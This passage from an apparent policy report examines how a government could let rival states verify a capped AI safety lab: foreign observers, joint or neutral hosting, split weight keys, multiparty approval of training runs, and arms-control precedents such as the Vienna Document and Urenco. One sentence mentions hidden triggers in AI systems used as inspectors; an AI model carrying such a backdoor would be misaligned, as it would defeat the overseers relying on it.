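A government could copy several of these terms for foreign observers. The right to publish a refusal is particularly useful because it shows that something is being withheld without revealing what it is. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the pilot. Staff interviews need more protection than they have had so far. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who have read about the case may be reluctant to talk to an observer, especially one who works for a foreign government.

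None of these evaluators represents a rival state, and the companies can replace any they dislike. Amodei wants to make the arrangement compulsory, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. But American evaluators enforcing an American law would not necessarily reassure Beijing. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China has voiced concern that American calls to slow AI development are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up. Amodei's support for keeping advanced chips from China does not ease this concern.

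### When Britain had to wait

For years, the British AI Security Institute has tested American models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. That access looked less secure after 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without giving it to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

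Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's account of the report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before American partners received the models. The institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

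The restriction did not last long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Indian Express reports that when asked how long the access would last, he said that those who rely on other people's technology "have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

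Britain had to wait even though it is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so China could expect to wait longer and receive less. The official's reason for the delay would apply much more strongly to China, because a model that finds flaws in American computer systems would be most dangerous in the hands of a government that might exploit them.

But that reason applies to using a model, and a rival can check a cap without using one. Counting chips or reading a power meter doesn't help observers attack a hospital or a bank. A government could therefore promise immediate access to evidence about the scale of its training and a later date for testing the models themselves. The agreement should set a maximum delay, perhaps 60 days after the end of a run. If the host could extend the delay whenever it liked, the rival couldn't tell a security review from an attempt to hide something.

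Britain lost and regained its access through informal decisions that nobody had to explain in public, and it had a friendly minister to argue its case. A rival would want written rules and a procedure for disputes. It would probably also want the right to withhold access to its own labs if the host broke those rules. Britain could not threaten to do that because it had no major AI developer of its own.

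### What a spy could gain

An observer can't memorise a model's weights but can easily remember a good idea. The transformer, which by the estimate given earlier cut the computing needed for a given capability about sevenfold, is simple enough to sketch on a whiteboard. A secret improvement half as useful would be worth more to a rival than years of accurate reports about a safety lab's chips. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds some details of model design even from METR because it fears leaks, although it generally tries to share them when they really matter to an assessment.

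Observers checking a cap on the scale of the lab's work do not need to learn the lab's research ideas. Most of the serious espionage risk comes from access that tells them little about scale, such as talking freely with engineers or having a desk in the room where the next training run is planned. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is much worse when observers are checking the lab's purpose, because the useful evidence is in the training tasks and in what researchers say to one another.

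Resident observers also have time to befriend people who may later be useful to an intelligence service. Reuters found AI companies considering whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work and whether to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A neutral body inspecting both American and Chinese labs couldn't follow the second rule as an organization, but it could apply the rule to individuals and keep its teams apart. METR does this with the staff it has placed at Anthropic, who can't share what they see with METR colleagues on other projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds cooling-off periods to its protocols.

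The observers' own computers are another weak point. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency holding notes on both superpowers' most secret AI work would attract far more capable attackers. Its inspectors should therefore leave as much evidence as possible at the lab, under seals that neither side can open alone.

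A sensible first offer would be a yearly quota of short-notice inspections limited to chips, logs and power, with a small resident team at the door of the data hall. This would show a rival most of what observers can learn about scale while keeping them away from the lab's methods. The host could add private interviews and searches of training tasks once each side had seen how the other behaved. Using AI systems as inspectors would have to wait until there is a convincing way to rule out hidden triggers in them.

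How much a lab can show foreign observers also depends on its technical lead. A lab that trains models a year behind the best companies, mostly with published methods, has little worth stealing and can be quite open. The lab Samuel Hammond proposes would be far ahead of industry, so it would frighten a rival most and have the most to lose by letting observers in.

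## Joint and allied hosting

Foreign observers can watch a safety lab only while its government lets them in. Partners who own part of the lab are in a stronger position, because they help decide what it trains and can hold some of the means to stop it. A government could offer a share to its allies or to the rival itself, or it could put the lab in a neutral country.

### Who would control what

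The table gives a likely arrangement for each kind of shared lab.

| | Shared among allies | Shared with the rival | On neutral territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | On the leading ally's soil, under its laws | On one rival's soil, or divided between the two | A joint body owns them; the neutral state controls the land and the power supply |
| Weights | The leading ally holds them; partners get access or licensed copies | Stored so that neither side can unlock them alone | The joint body holds them; members share the keys |
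| Staff | Citizens of member states, with security clearance | Mixed teams, with each side choosing its own people | International staff and local technicians |
| Power to stop a run | The leading ally, and partners if the agreement says so | Either side | Members under the rules; the host by cutting the power |
| Main weakness | The rival has no part in it | Each side can steal from the other | Both sides can put pressure on the host |

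No shared safety lab is publicly known, so the nearest working example is civilian supercomputing in Europe. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and more than 30 countries, owns the JUPITER supercomputer, and a German research centre at Jülich operates it. Germany and the EU share the cost and the computing time.

Sharing a lab with the rival would be the most direct way to show it what the lab is doing, since the rival's own staff would be there to see the work. But Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project to build frontier AI neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage and stolen models is too high. Bucknall and colleagues are also warier of shared infrastructure than of joint verification research, partly because a partner could use general-purpose computers for harmful projects. They do see one advantage in using the same machines, which is that each side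 can more easily notice if the other is getting ahead.

A neutral site has a nuclear precedent. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The agency owns the uranium and Kazakhstan guards the plant where it is stored. But a frontier model, unlike uranium, is a file that can be copied. Both superpowers' spies would want it, and a neutral host state might not be able to keep either side out.

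### Approval by several parties

Partners need rules for at least three decisions: starting a large run, stopping one and moving the weights. A sensible agreement would make it hard to start a run or move the weights, and easy to stop a run. For example, every partner might have to approve a run above a certain size, but any one partner could halt it. To prevent a partner from using this power to wreck the research, the agreement could end each halt after two weeks unless a second partner supported it.

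The simplest way to enforce such rules is to put people from each partner in the control room and fit the main power switches with several locks. A more ambitious method, which Belfield calls "multiparty control", would make the chips themselves require every party's signature. It resembles the hardware proposals described earlier and raises the same doubts about whether the chips would be secure against a state that owns them.

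The lab can encrypt its stored weights and divide the key among the partners so that a set number of them must cooperate to recover it, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three partners should be able to recover it. The lab draws a straight line that has height 7 at position 0 and rises by 3 at each step. It gives each partner one of the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two partners can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One partner can't, because many lines pass through a single point. If three partners have to agree, the lab uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

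The number of approvals a run needs matters a good deal. Suppose a leading government proposes a run and four partners vote on it independently. In this example, with invented numbers, each partner approves a sound run 95% of the time and fails to object to a run with a hidden military purpose 30% of the time.

| Rule | Sound runs that go ahead | Runs with a hidden military purpose that go ahead |
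|---|---|---|
| All four partners must approve | 81% | 0.8% |
| Any three of the four must approve | 99% | 8% |

But the partners would probably not be so independent. If all four rely on the leading government for defence and copy its vote, their signatures add nothing.

Britain held a formal veto of this kind over the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. British officials gave that consent in July 1945 without seriously reviewing the decision. A year later, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and in 1948 Britain gave up the veto.

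Rivals may be more willing to share the approval equipment than to share the lab itself. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. A government could publish the design of its locks and signature systems so that a rival could look for ways around them.

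### What the host state can still do

The host state can ignore all these rules if it is willing to break the agreement openly. It can expel the foreign staff, take the chips and start its own run. A treaty could make the site legally inviolable, as CERN's premises near Geneva are, but the host could still send in soldiers.

Pooling chips in one country can therefore increase the danger to a rival. In the earlier example, a lab with 100,000 chips needed about 145 days to match the largest run in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. A host that could afford only 25,000 chips by itself would need about 580 days, so seizing its partners' share would shorten that time by more than a year.

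The partners could avoid this by keeping a quarter of the chips in each of four countries, but Belfield sees drawbacks. In an experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. More sites are also harder to guard, and he thinks spreading out the project would make it harder to convince outsiders that no secret run was under way.

The weights are also vulnerable whenever the lab uses them. A divided key protects a stored copy, but the lab must decrypt the weights to run the model, and the host physically controls the chips. The partners could instead divide the model itself. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, so one country could run the lower half and another the upper half.

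In the invented run described at the start, which trains 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens over 87 days, the link between the two halves would have to carry roughly 700 gigabits a second in each direction. Modern optical cables can do this. The estimate assumes that each token passes between the halves as about 16,000 numbers of two bytes each. With the model split this way, neither country could run it without the other. But a host that kept its half would still have a useful start, because it would need to retrain only the missing layers.

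### Two proposals for a shared frontier project

Belfield and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative have each published a plan for several countries to train frontier models together. The Oxford plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), is for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone.

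| | Belfield's US-led partnership | The Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies | Bridge powers, without the United States or China |
| Sites | Clusters in the United States | A few core sites, fewer than the number of members |
| Decisions | The US government decides; it informs or consults the others | Governments supervise; appointed leaders run daily work |
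| Security | US security agencies protect the sites and vet staff | Little detail; avoid foreign-owned computers where possible |
| Use of the models | Central access, or copies for monitored licence holders | Members choose between licences, central access and open release |
| Outsiders | Rivals stay out but could receive information and inspect | Looser forms of partnership, subject to national security |

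Belfield compares his project with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different shares and received different levels of access. The allies have bargaining power because the advanced chip industry depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But he doubts that Washington would accept a system in which its partners could outvote it. The partners' main protection would be their freedom to negotiate terms before joining and to leave afterwards.

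The Oxford blueprint's main purpose is to free its members from dependence on American and Chinese AI. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. They admit that their project would need continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell, so the US government could limit a partnership it didn't belong to.

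Both plans are meant to produce competitive frontier models, not to create a safety lab, and according to the blueprint, the partnership would strengthen its members' armed forces. A government that wanted to reassure a rival would have to add limits that these plans lack, such as a cap on computing power and a ban on military use.

### Would a rival feel safer?

Belfield thinks hosting the lab jointly with allies would help reassure a rival. A leader planning a surprise attack with advanced AI would have to hide the plan from several governments and companies or persuade them to join it. The partners would also need to tell one another when a training run would begin, how long it would last and what data it would use, and they could pass some of this on to the rival. A country that had put most of its money and chips into the joint project would have less left for a secret one. Of three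 ways the West could build advanced AI, Belfield judges an allied project the most peaceful but the least feasible. He considers a national project the most threatening and places a private one in between.

The same plan gives a rival strong reasons to worry. Belfield wants the partnership to have a "clear lead" over everyone else, and expects the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips to continue. He argues that a comfortable lead would give the partners time to be careful. To Beijing, though, that lead would look much like the monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. His comparison also leaves out a small national lab that stays behind industry, which might alarm China less than a large, well-protected allied lab.

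In the early 1960s, the United States proposed a Multilateral Force of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, which NATO countries would own together and operate with crews drawn from several countries. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. American officials hoped that a share in the force would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. Soviet leaders saw the force as a way of giving West Germany nuclear weapons, and refused to agree to a non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. The United States abandoned the plan in the mid-1960s.

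The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly warns that today Washington and Beijing may each take the other's growing control over its AI companies as proof that it is militarising AI. If every serious forum on AI safety excludes China, Beijing will also have more reason to regard safety as a cover for containment. The article favours a 2026 suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to build a global body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China. But it expects any proposal to share even defensive AI capabilities with China to be "politically radioactive" in Washington.

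Partners reassure a rival only if they would expose a change of purpose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a host secretly turns a shared lab to military use. Each of four partners has a 50% chance of noticing, and a partner that notices has a 40% chance of making it public. The chance that at least one partner exposes the change is then 59%. If the partners expect to benefit from the military work, those that notice might make it public only 5% of the time, which lowers the chance of exposure to about 10%. A rival should therefore care less about the number of partners than about what they would lose by staying silent. An Indian or Swiss team would probably reassure Beijing more than a British one, and a British team might say more if Britain did not depend on Washington for access to models.

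### China's cooperation organisation

China has created an international AI body, though not a joint laboratory. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that eight more countries soon joined and that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

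The Russian analyst Anna Sytnik examined the WAICO agreement in the newspaper *Kommersant*. According to her article, *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), any state may join, and each member has one vote in the council. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. It does not create a permanent independent scientific body, provide for binding arbitration, or cap any single donor's share of the budget. Sytnik therefore doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence.

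WAICO's plans include training places, standards and joint projects. Its members have not agreed to share frontier training runs or inspect one another's data centres, though it could become a place to discuss both. A few days before the November summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). The offer has the same weakness as an American invitation to China would, because a safety lab that WAICO ran in Shanghai would leave the machines under Chinese control. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country signed the agreement, while Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that the Russian government formally accepted it in November.

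Competition between the two camps also makes neutral hosts harder to find. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to protect supplies of chips and other AI technology, in June 2026, and then became a founding member of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington drafted a warning that members of both could lose their place in Pax Silica. This was only a draft, but a state considering hosting a neutral lab would have to ask whether it could still buy American chips.

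### CERN

The European laboratory for particle physics, CERN, is the usual model for international AI projects. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954 because few could afford large accelerators alone. They shared the machines, costs and scientific results but kept their universities, power reactors and weapons laboratories national. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

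The Soviet Union never joined CERN, but its physicists worked with the organization for much of the Cold War. In 1967 the two sides agreed that CERN would supply equipment for a new accelerator at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, and that CERN's scientists could do experiments there. The accelerator was the most powerful in the world when it opened, so the exchange benefited Western research as well as building goodwill.

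This cooperation was possible largely because there was little to steal. CERN would have published the results anyway, and nobody could turn them into a weapon in a few weeks. Belfield makes the same point about other scientific megaprojects that rivals have shared, including the International Space Station. A safety lab could copy CERN's ban on military work and publish its harmless results, but if it copied CERN's openness completely, it would also publish its dangerous models, and both rivals and criminals could download them.

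CERN also shows that political events can end scientific cooperation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and later decided not to renew its cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred researchers at Russian institutes lost their access, although the members kept a separate agreement with an international research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. If the United States and China shared a safety lab, a crisis over Taiwan could close it when each country most needed to know what the other was doing.

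### The Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency

Argentina and Brazil found a way to check each other's nuclear plants without sharing a laboratory. In the 1980s both were enriching uranium in plants that international inspectors could not enter. In 1987 President Alfonsín of Argentina took President José Sarney of Brazil to see the Argentine plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney invited him to a Brazilian enrichment site the following year. In 1991 the two countries created a permanent agency, ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

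Argentina and Brazil share nuclear inspectors, a common system for accounting for nuclear material, and a small secretariat, but each kept its own plants, uranium, scientists and designs. The United States and China could organise inspections of their AI safety labs in the same way. This would avoid many of the problems of a joint lab, because no chips or model weights would have to cross a border. It would work best if the two labs were similar in size, because otherwise one country would reveal much more than the other.

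Other countries had reason to ask whether Argentina and Brazil, which inspected each other's nuclear sites, might cover for each other. The two governments answered this in December 1991 by signing an agreement with ABACC (their joint inspection agency) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that gave IAEA inspectors access as well. A bloc of allies running a safety lab would face the same question from China, and could answer it by admitting inspectors from outside the bloc.

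Brazil still protected some of its technology. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at a new plant in Resende, and international inspectors complained that they could not see enough. After months of talks, the two sides agreed on a way for inspectors to check the plant without seeing the centrifuges.

Conditions in South America were unusually good. Both countries had returned to civilian rule by 1985, neither had a bomb, and their leaders wanted closer trade. The agency helped better relations last, but it did not create them.

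### Urenco

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, resembles an allied AI project more closely, because its owners share a technology that can produce material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to pool their work on centrifuges. The British and Dutch governments now each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on important questions such as security rules and technology exports. Each state remained responsible for protecting the plants on its territory, and Britain kept its nuclear weapons programme separate.

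A partner could use this arrangement to slow the others down. In the late 1970s, Dutch politicians delayed Urenco's plans to enrich uranium for Brazil because they wanted stronger guarantees against its use in weapons. The deal went ahead, but the delay added to West German interest in a plant at home, and one opened at Gronau in 1985. The episode supports Belfield's view that partners can restrain a project, but it suggests that a frustrated partner will build its own capacity.

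Urenco is better known for the theft of its centrifuge designs by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 Khan took a job with a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor on the centrifuges. Two years later, he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant helping to translate secret German documents about an advanced model. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, which became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to use old centrifuges descended from one of the designs he took.

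Frits Veerman, who shared an office with Khan, reported his suspicions to his superiors and later lost his job. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said 30 years later that the authorities had considered arresting Khan but that the CIA had asked them to keep watching him instead. A rival that relies on partners to expose misconduct therefore runs the risk that they will notice it and keep quiet.

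Sharing also made the theft worse, since Khan took German secrets from a Dutch plant while working for a subcontractor. Urenco's owners were more careful later, when they supplied centrifuges for plants in France and the United States as "black boxes", which operators could use without learning how to make them. A safety lab could similarly let its partners test a model and read the results without giving them the weights or the training code.

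### Objections and replies

Countries usually share a project to split its cost, but a rich country could easily afford a small safety lab alone. A lab capped at 10,000 chips would spend $300 million on them, at $30,000 each. By contrast, Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost more than $20 billion. Partners' money is therefore most useful for large labs, which would also frighten a rival most. To attract partners to a small lab, the government would have to offer something other than shared costs, such as early access to safety findings.

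Joint projects are often slow. Bucknall and colleagues point out that ITER, a fusion reactor in France whose members include the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule. AI research loses its value much faster than fusion research, because studying a two-year-old model may reveal little about the newest ones. The partners could reduce delays by approving a yearly programme, letting the lab's director start small runs within it, and voting only on large ones. Some delay is useful, because a lab that needs several governments' approval can't surprise a rival with a very large run.

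Each new partner also brings more people who could leak secrets. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the British physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, but points out that the United States has long shared sensitive intelligence and weapons technology with close allies. He proposes that American agencies run security, with strict vetting. That might protect the weights from a rival's spies, but the partners would then depend on American officials for access to the evidence they are meant to check. The partners should therefore have a right to see power readings and run logs and to interview staff, and the host's security service should not be able to withdraw that right.

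Export controls are a more serious problem for a lab shared with China. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. A neutral site would not avoid the controls, because they also apply to American chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule on remote access tightened them further. Congress or the Commerce Department could make an exception for the lab, but a later government could cancel it. Each side could also bring its own chips, though China would then contribute weaker hardware and might resent the comparison. Inspections on the Argentine-Brazilian model would need far fewer exceptions.

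A partner may also leave, or the others may expel it. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because it had bought a Russian air-defence system. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts, and replacing them cost the programme hundreds of millions of dollars. A partner leaving an AI lab would take its knowledge with it and might keep copies of the weights. The agreement should specify what happens to the chips and require the lab to re-encrypt the stored weights so that the former partner's share of the key no longer works.

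The partners could also agree that no large run may start for six months after anyone gives notice to leave. The delay would give the other partners time to find out why, and the departing partner should be free to tell the rival too. If it is leaving because the lab has changed its purpose, its departure may be the rival's clearest warning of that change.

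## How unilateral and reciprocal promises have lasted

A rival that believes a government's first notice or cap still has to guess how long the policy will last. Washington and Moscow have made many promises of restraint since the 1980s, some alone and some together, and their record gives a rough idea of what makes such promises last.

### The Soviet test moratorium

In July 1985, less than five months after becoming leader of the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. The halt began on 6 August, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium. The Soviet Union went almost 19 months without a test, while the United States carried out more than 20.

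*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) gives several reasons for the American refusal. Officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun a similar halt in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later, and Gorbachev's promise came with no means of verification. The timing also suited Moscow, which had nearly finished modernising its nuclear forces while the United States was still doing so. President Reagan complained that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would prevent the Americans from catching up. Some of his officials suspected that the offer was really aimed at his missile-defence programme, and Soviet papers from 1986 partly support this suspicion. Gorbachev had also written to Reagan only a day before telling the public, which made the offer look like propaganda.

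Reagan instead offered to let Soviet experts measure a test in Nevada. The offer led to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, but the moratorium had ended by then.

Gorbachev tied the end of the Soviet nuclear test moratorium to American actions, which gave the United States control of the timing. In March 1986 he said the moratorium would last until the next US test, which came on 10 April. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, the Soviet news agency announced the next day that the moratorium was ending, but Gorbachev extended it again after the Chernobyl accident. By December senior officials wanted to end it. In a secret memo translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986) told the leadership that the moratorium had been politically valuable but that the United States had carried out 23 tests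 in the meantime. They proposed telling the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the other nuclear powers before the policy changed.

Later that month the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. It counted 24 US tests, four of them unannounced, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The American test came in early February and the Soviet one on 26 February. NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported that between the two tests, Soviet officials ordered visiting American scientists at the main test site to switch off their monitoring equipment for at least three days. The scientists lost their readings just before a test, although they could tell from the order that one was coming.

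The moratorium led to no limit on testing while it lasted. Bidgood and Revill credit it with helping to revive the subject, since the two sides held six meetings of testing experts between July 1986 and July 1987 and then agreed to full negotiations. They also cite studies that found it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public and US allies. Gorbachev had more success with the new one-year halt he declared in October 1991. Congress responded with a law that suspended American tests from the following autumn, and the United States was still observing its own moratorium in 2026.

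### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list. The policy continued after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, with Bush and Boris Yeltsin, who now spoke for Russia, announcing further cuts in January 1992.

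Some of the cuts were fast and easy to see. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes bomber crews taxiing their aircraft away from the alert areas at 11 bases on the day after Bush's speech. By that evening no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in over 30 years. Koch (2018), under the same title, reports that the US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. By May 1992 Russia had moved the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics onto its own territory.

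Much of what the two sides gave up had become a burden. According to NTI, a US nonprofit working on nuclear risks, a study by the American military's Joint Staff had already recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive, unreliable and largely obsolete. A Soviet official estimated that his country's cuts would save 11 billion roubles. By the logic of costly signals, the cuts were weak evidence of good intentions, but they did reduce the number of weapons that a failing Soviet state might lose control of, which was Bush's main worry.

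Neither side verified the other's cuts. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe this as a choice of speed over durability, since the declarations were not legally binding and included no exchange of data. Gorbachev had also proposed negotiating a verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the United States was not ready and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. In 2004 a senior State Department official, Stephen Rademaker, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not kept all its promises. Moscow replied that the promises had been a goodwill gesture, not obligations. Neither government could settle the matter, because they had no agreed count of warheads from before or after the cuts. American estimates of Russia's remaining tactical weapons have ranged from 1,000 to 2,000.

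Bidgood and Revill's comparison suggests three reasons why Moscow matched Washington's 1991 initiative after Washington had ignored Moscow's in 1985: relations were much better, both sides had largely finished modernising their forces, and the Soviet government badly needed to save money. The study also recommends that a government tell its rival privately before going public, but these two cases give that advice only limited support. Gorbachev gave Reagan a day's warning in 1985 and was ignored, while Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours in 1991, though he also sent an envoy and telephoned. Koch notes that even America's allies heard too late for detailed consultation.

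The point about modernisation matters more for a safety lab, and it is discouraging. The United States and China are both expanding their AI computing quickly, so neither is likely to match a tight cap soon. Beijing could also make much the same complaint as Reagan if an American lab announced a cap just after finishing its largest training run. The government should therefore announce the cap before the lab begins its large runs.

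### Notice of military exercises in Europe

In September 1986, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed on rules to make a surprise attack in Europe harder to disguise as an exercise. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers if it involved 17,000 or more troops. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year and admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request. American officers made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

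The Vienna Document replaced these rules in 1990. Its 2011 version applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States and Russia. Davis, in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, gives the thresholds:

| | Troops | Tanks | Other armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 9,000 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
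| Foreign observers | 13,000 | 300 | 500 | 250 |

NATO governments complained that Russia avoided observers by dividing a large exercise into several smaller ones, each with fewer than 13,000 troops. Russia also used an exception for snap exercises. The rules waive the 42 days' notice when the troops themselves get no warning, so that commanders can test whether they are ready. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while Russian soldiers without insignia were taking over Crimea.

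A safety lab would want a similar exception. If researchers found a dangerous behaviour in a model already in public use, they might need to start a large run the next day to study it. The government could allow a few urgent runs a year, up to a fixed share of the lab's computing power, and require the lab to publish a notice on the day each one begins. Without these limits, the lab would soon call any run urgent if it preferred not to announce it.

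The Vienna Document also became outdated. Its members are supposed to reissue it every five years but have not done so since 2011. Any change needs consensus, and Davis reports that Russia refused to modernise the rules unless NATO changed its behaviour. A government that publishes its lab's notices unilaterally can at least improve the form whenever it likes.

### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

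The Vienna Document lets a state ask another about unusual military activity. The other state has 48 hours to answer, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can call a meeting. Ukraine used this procedure in April 2021, when Russian troops gathered near its border. Russia refused to explain and reportedly stayed away from the meeting, but accepted a Swiss inspection in two border regions in May. The inspectors' report is still not public.

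In January 2022, with Russian troops massing again, Latvia asked to inspect two other regions, and Russia refused, reportedly because of Covid-19. On 11 February Ukraine demanded an explanation and got none within 48 hours. Russia skipped the meeting on 15 February, saying it was doing nothing "extraordinary" near the border, according to Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting*. It also skipped a larger meeting on 18 February, six days before the invasion began. The US ambassador estimated there that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine (Carpenter, 2022, *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting*).

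Belarus behaved differently. When the Baltic states asked about its joint exercise with Russia, it answered that the exercise was below the threshold. It also attended a meeting on 14 February, though the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) denied that the procedure applied. Lithuania's statement, which the OSCE (2022) circulated, thanked Belarus for talking and contrasted it with Russia. Also on 14 February, Belarus and Ukraine agreed to observe each other's exercises. Ten days later Russian troops attacked Ukraine from Belarus, so Belarus's polite answer had revealed very little about what Russia would do there.

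Davis argues that the Vienna Document could not stop the build-up but still served as an early warning by drawing attention to it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that the procedure made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to accuse Russia publicly. This is true, but the procedure added little to what they already knew. Satellites had shown the troops, and Carpenter's estimate came from American intelligence. Russia's silence mainly helped already worried governments persuade others.

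Russia's silence was also an unreliable sign of a coming attack. Russia had refused to explain itself in 2014, the year it seized Crimea, and again in April 2021, after which it withdrew some of the troops. Anyone who treated a refusal as proof of an attack would have been wrong in one case out of three. The Covid-19 excuse weakened the signal further, because a peaceful government might have used it too.

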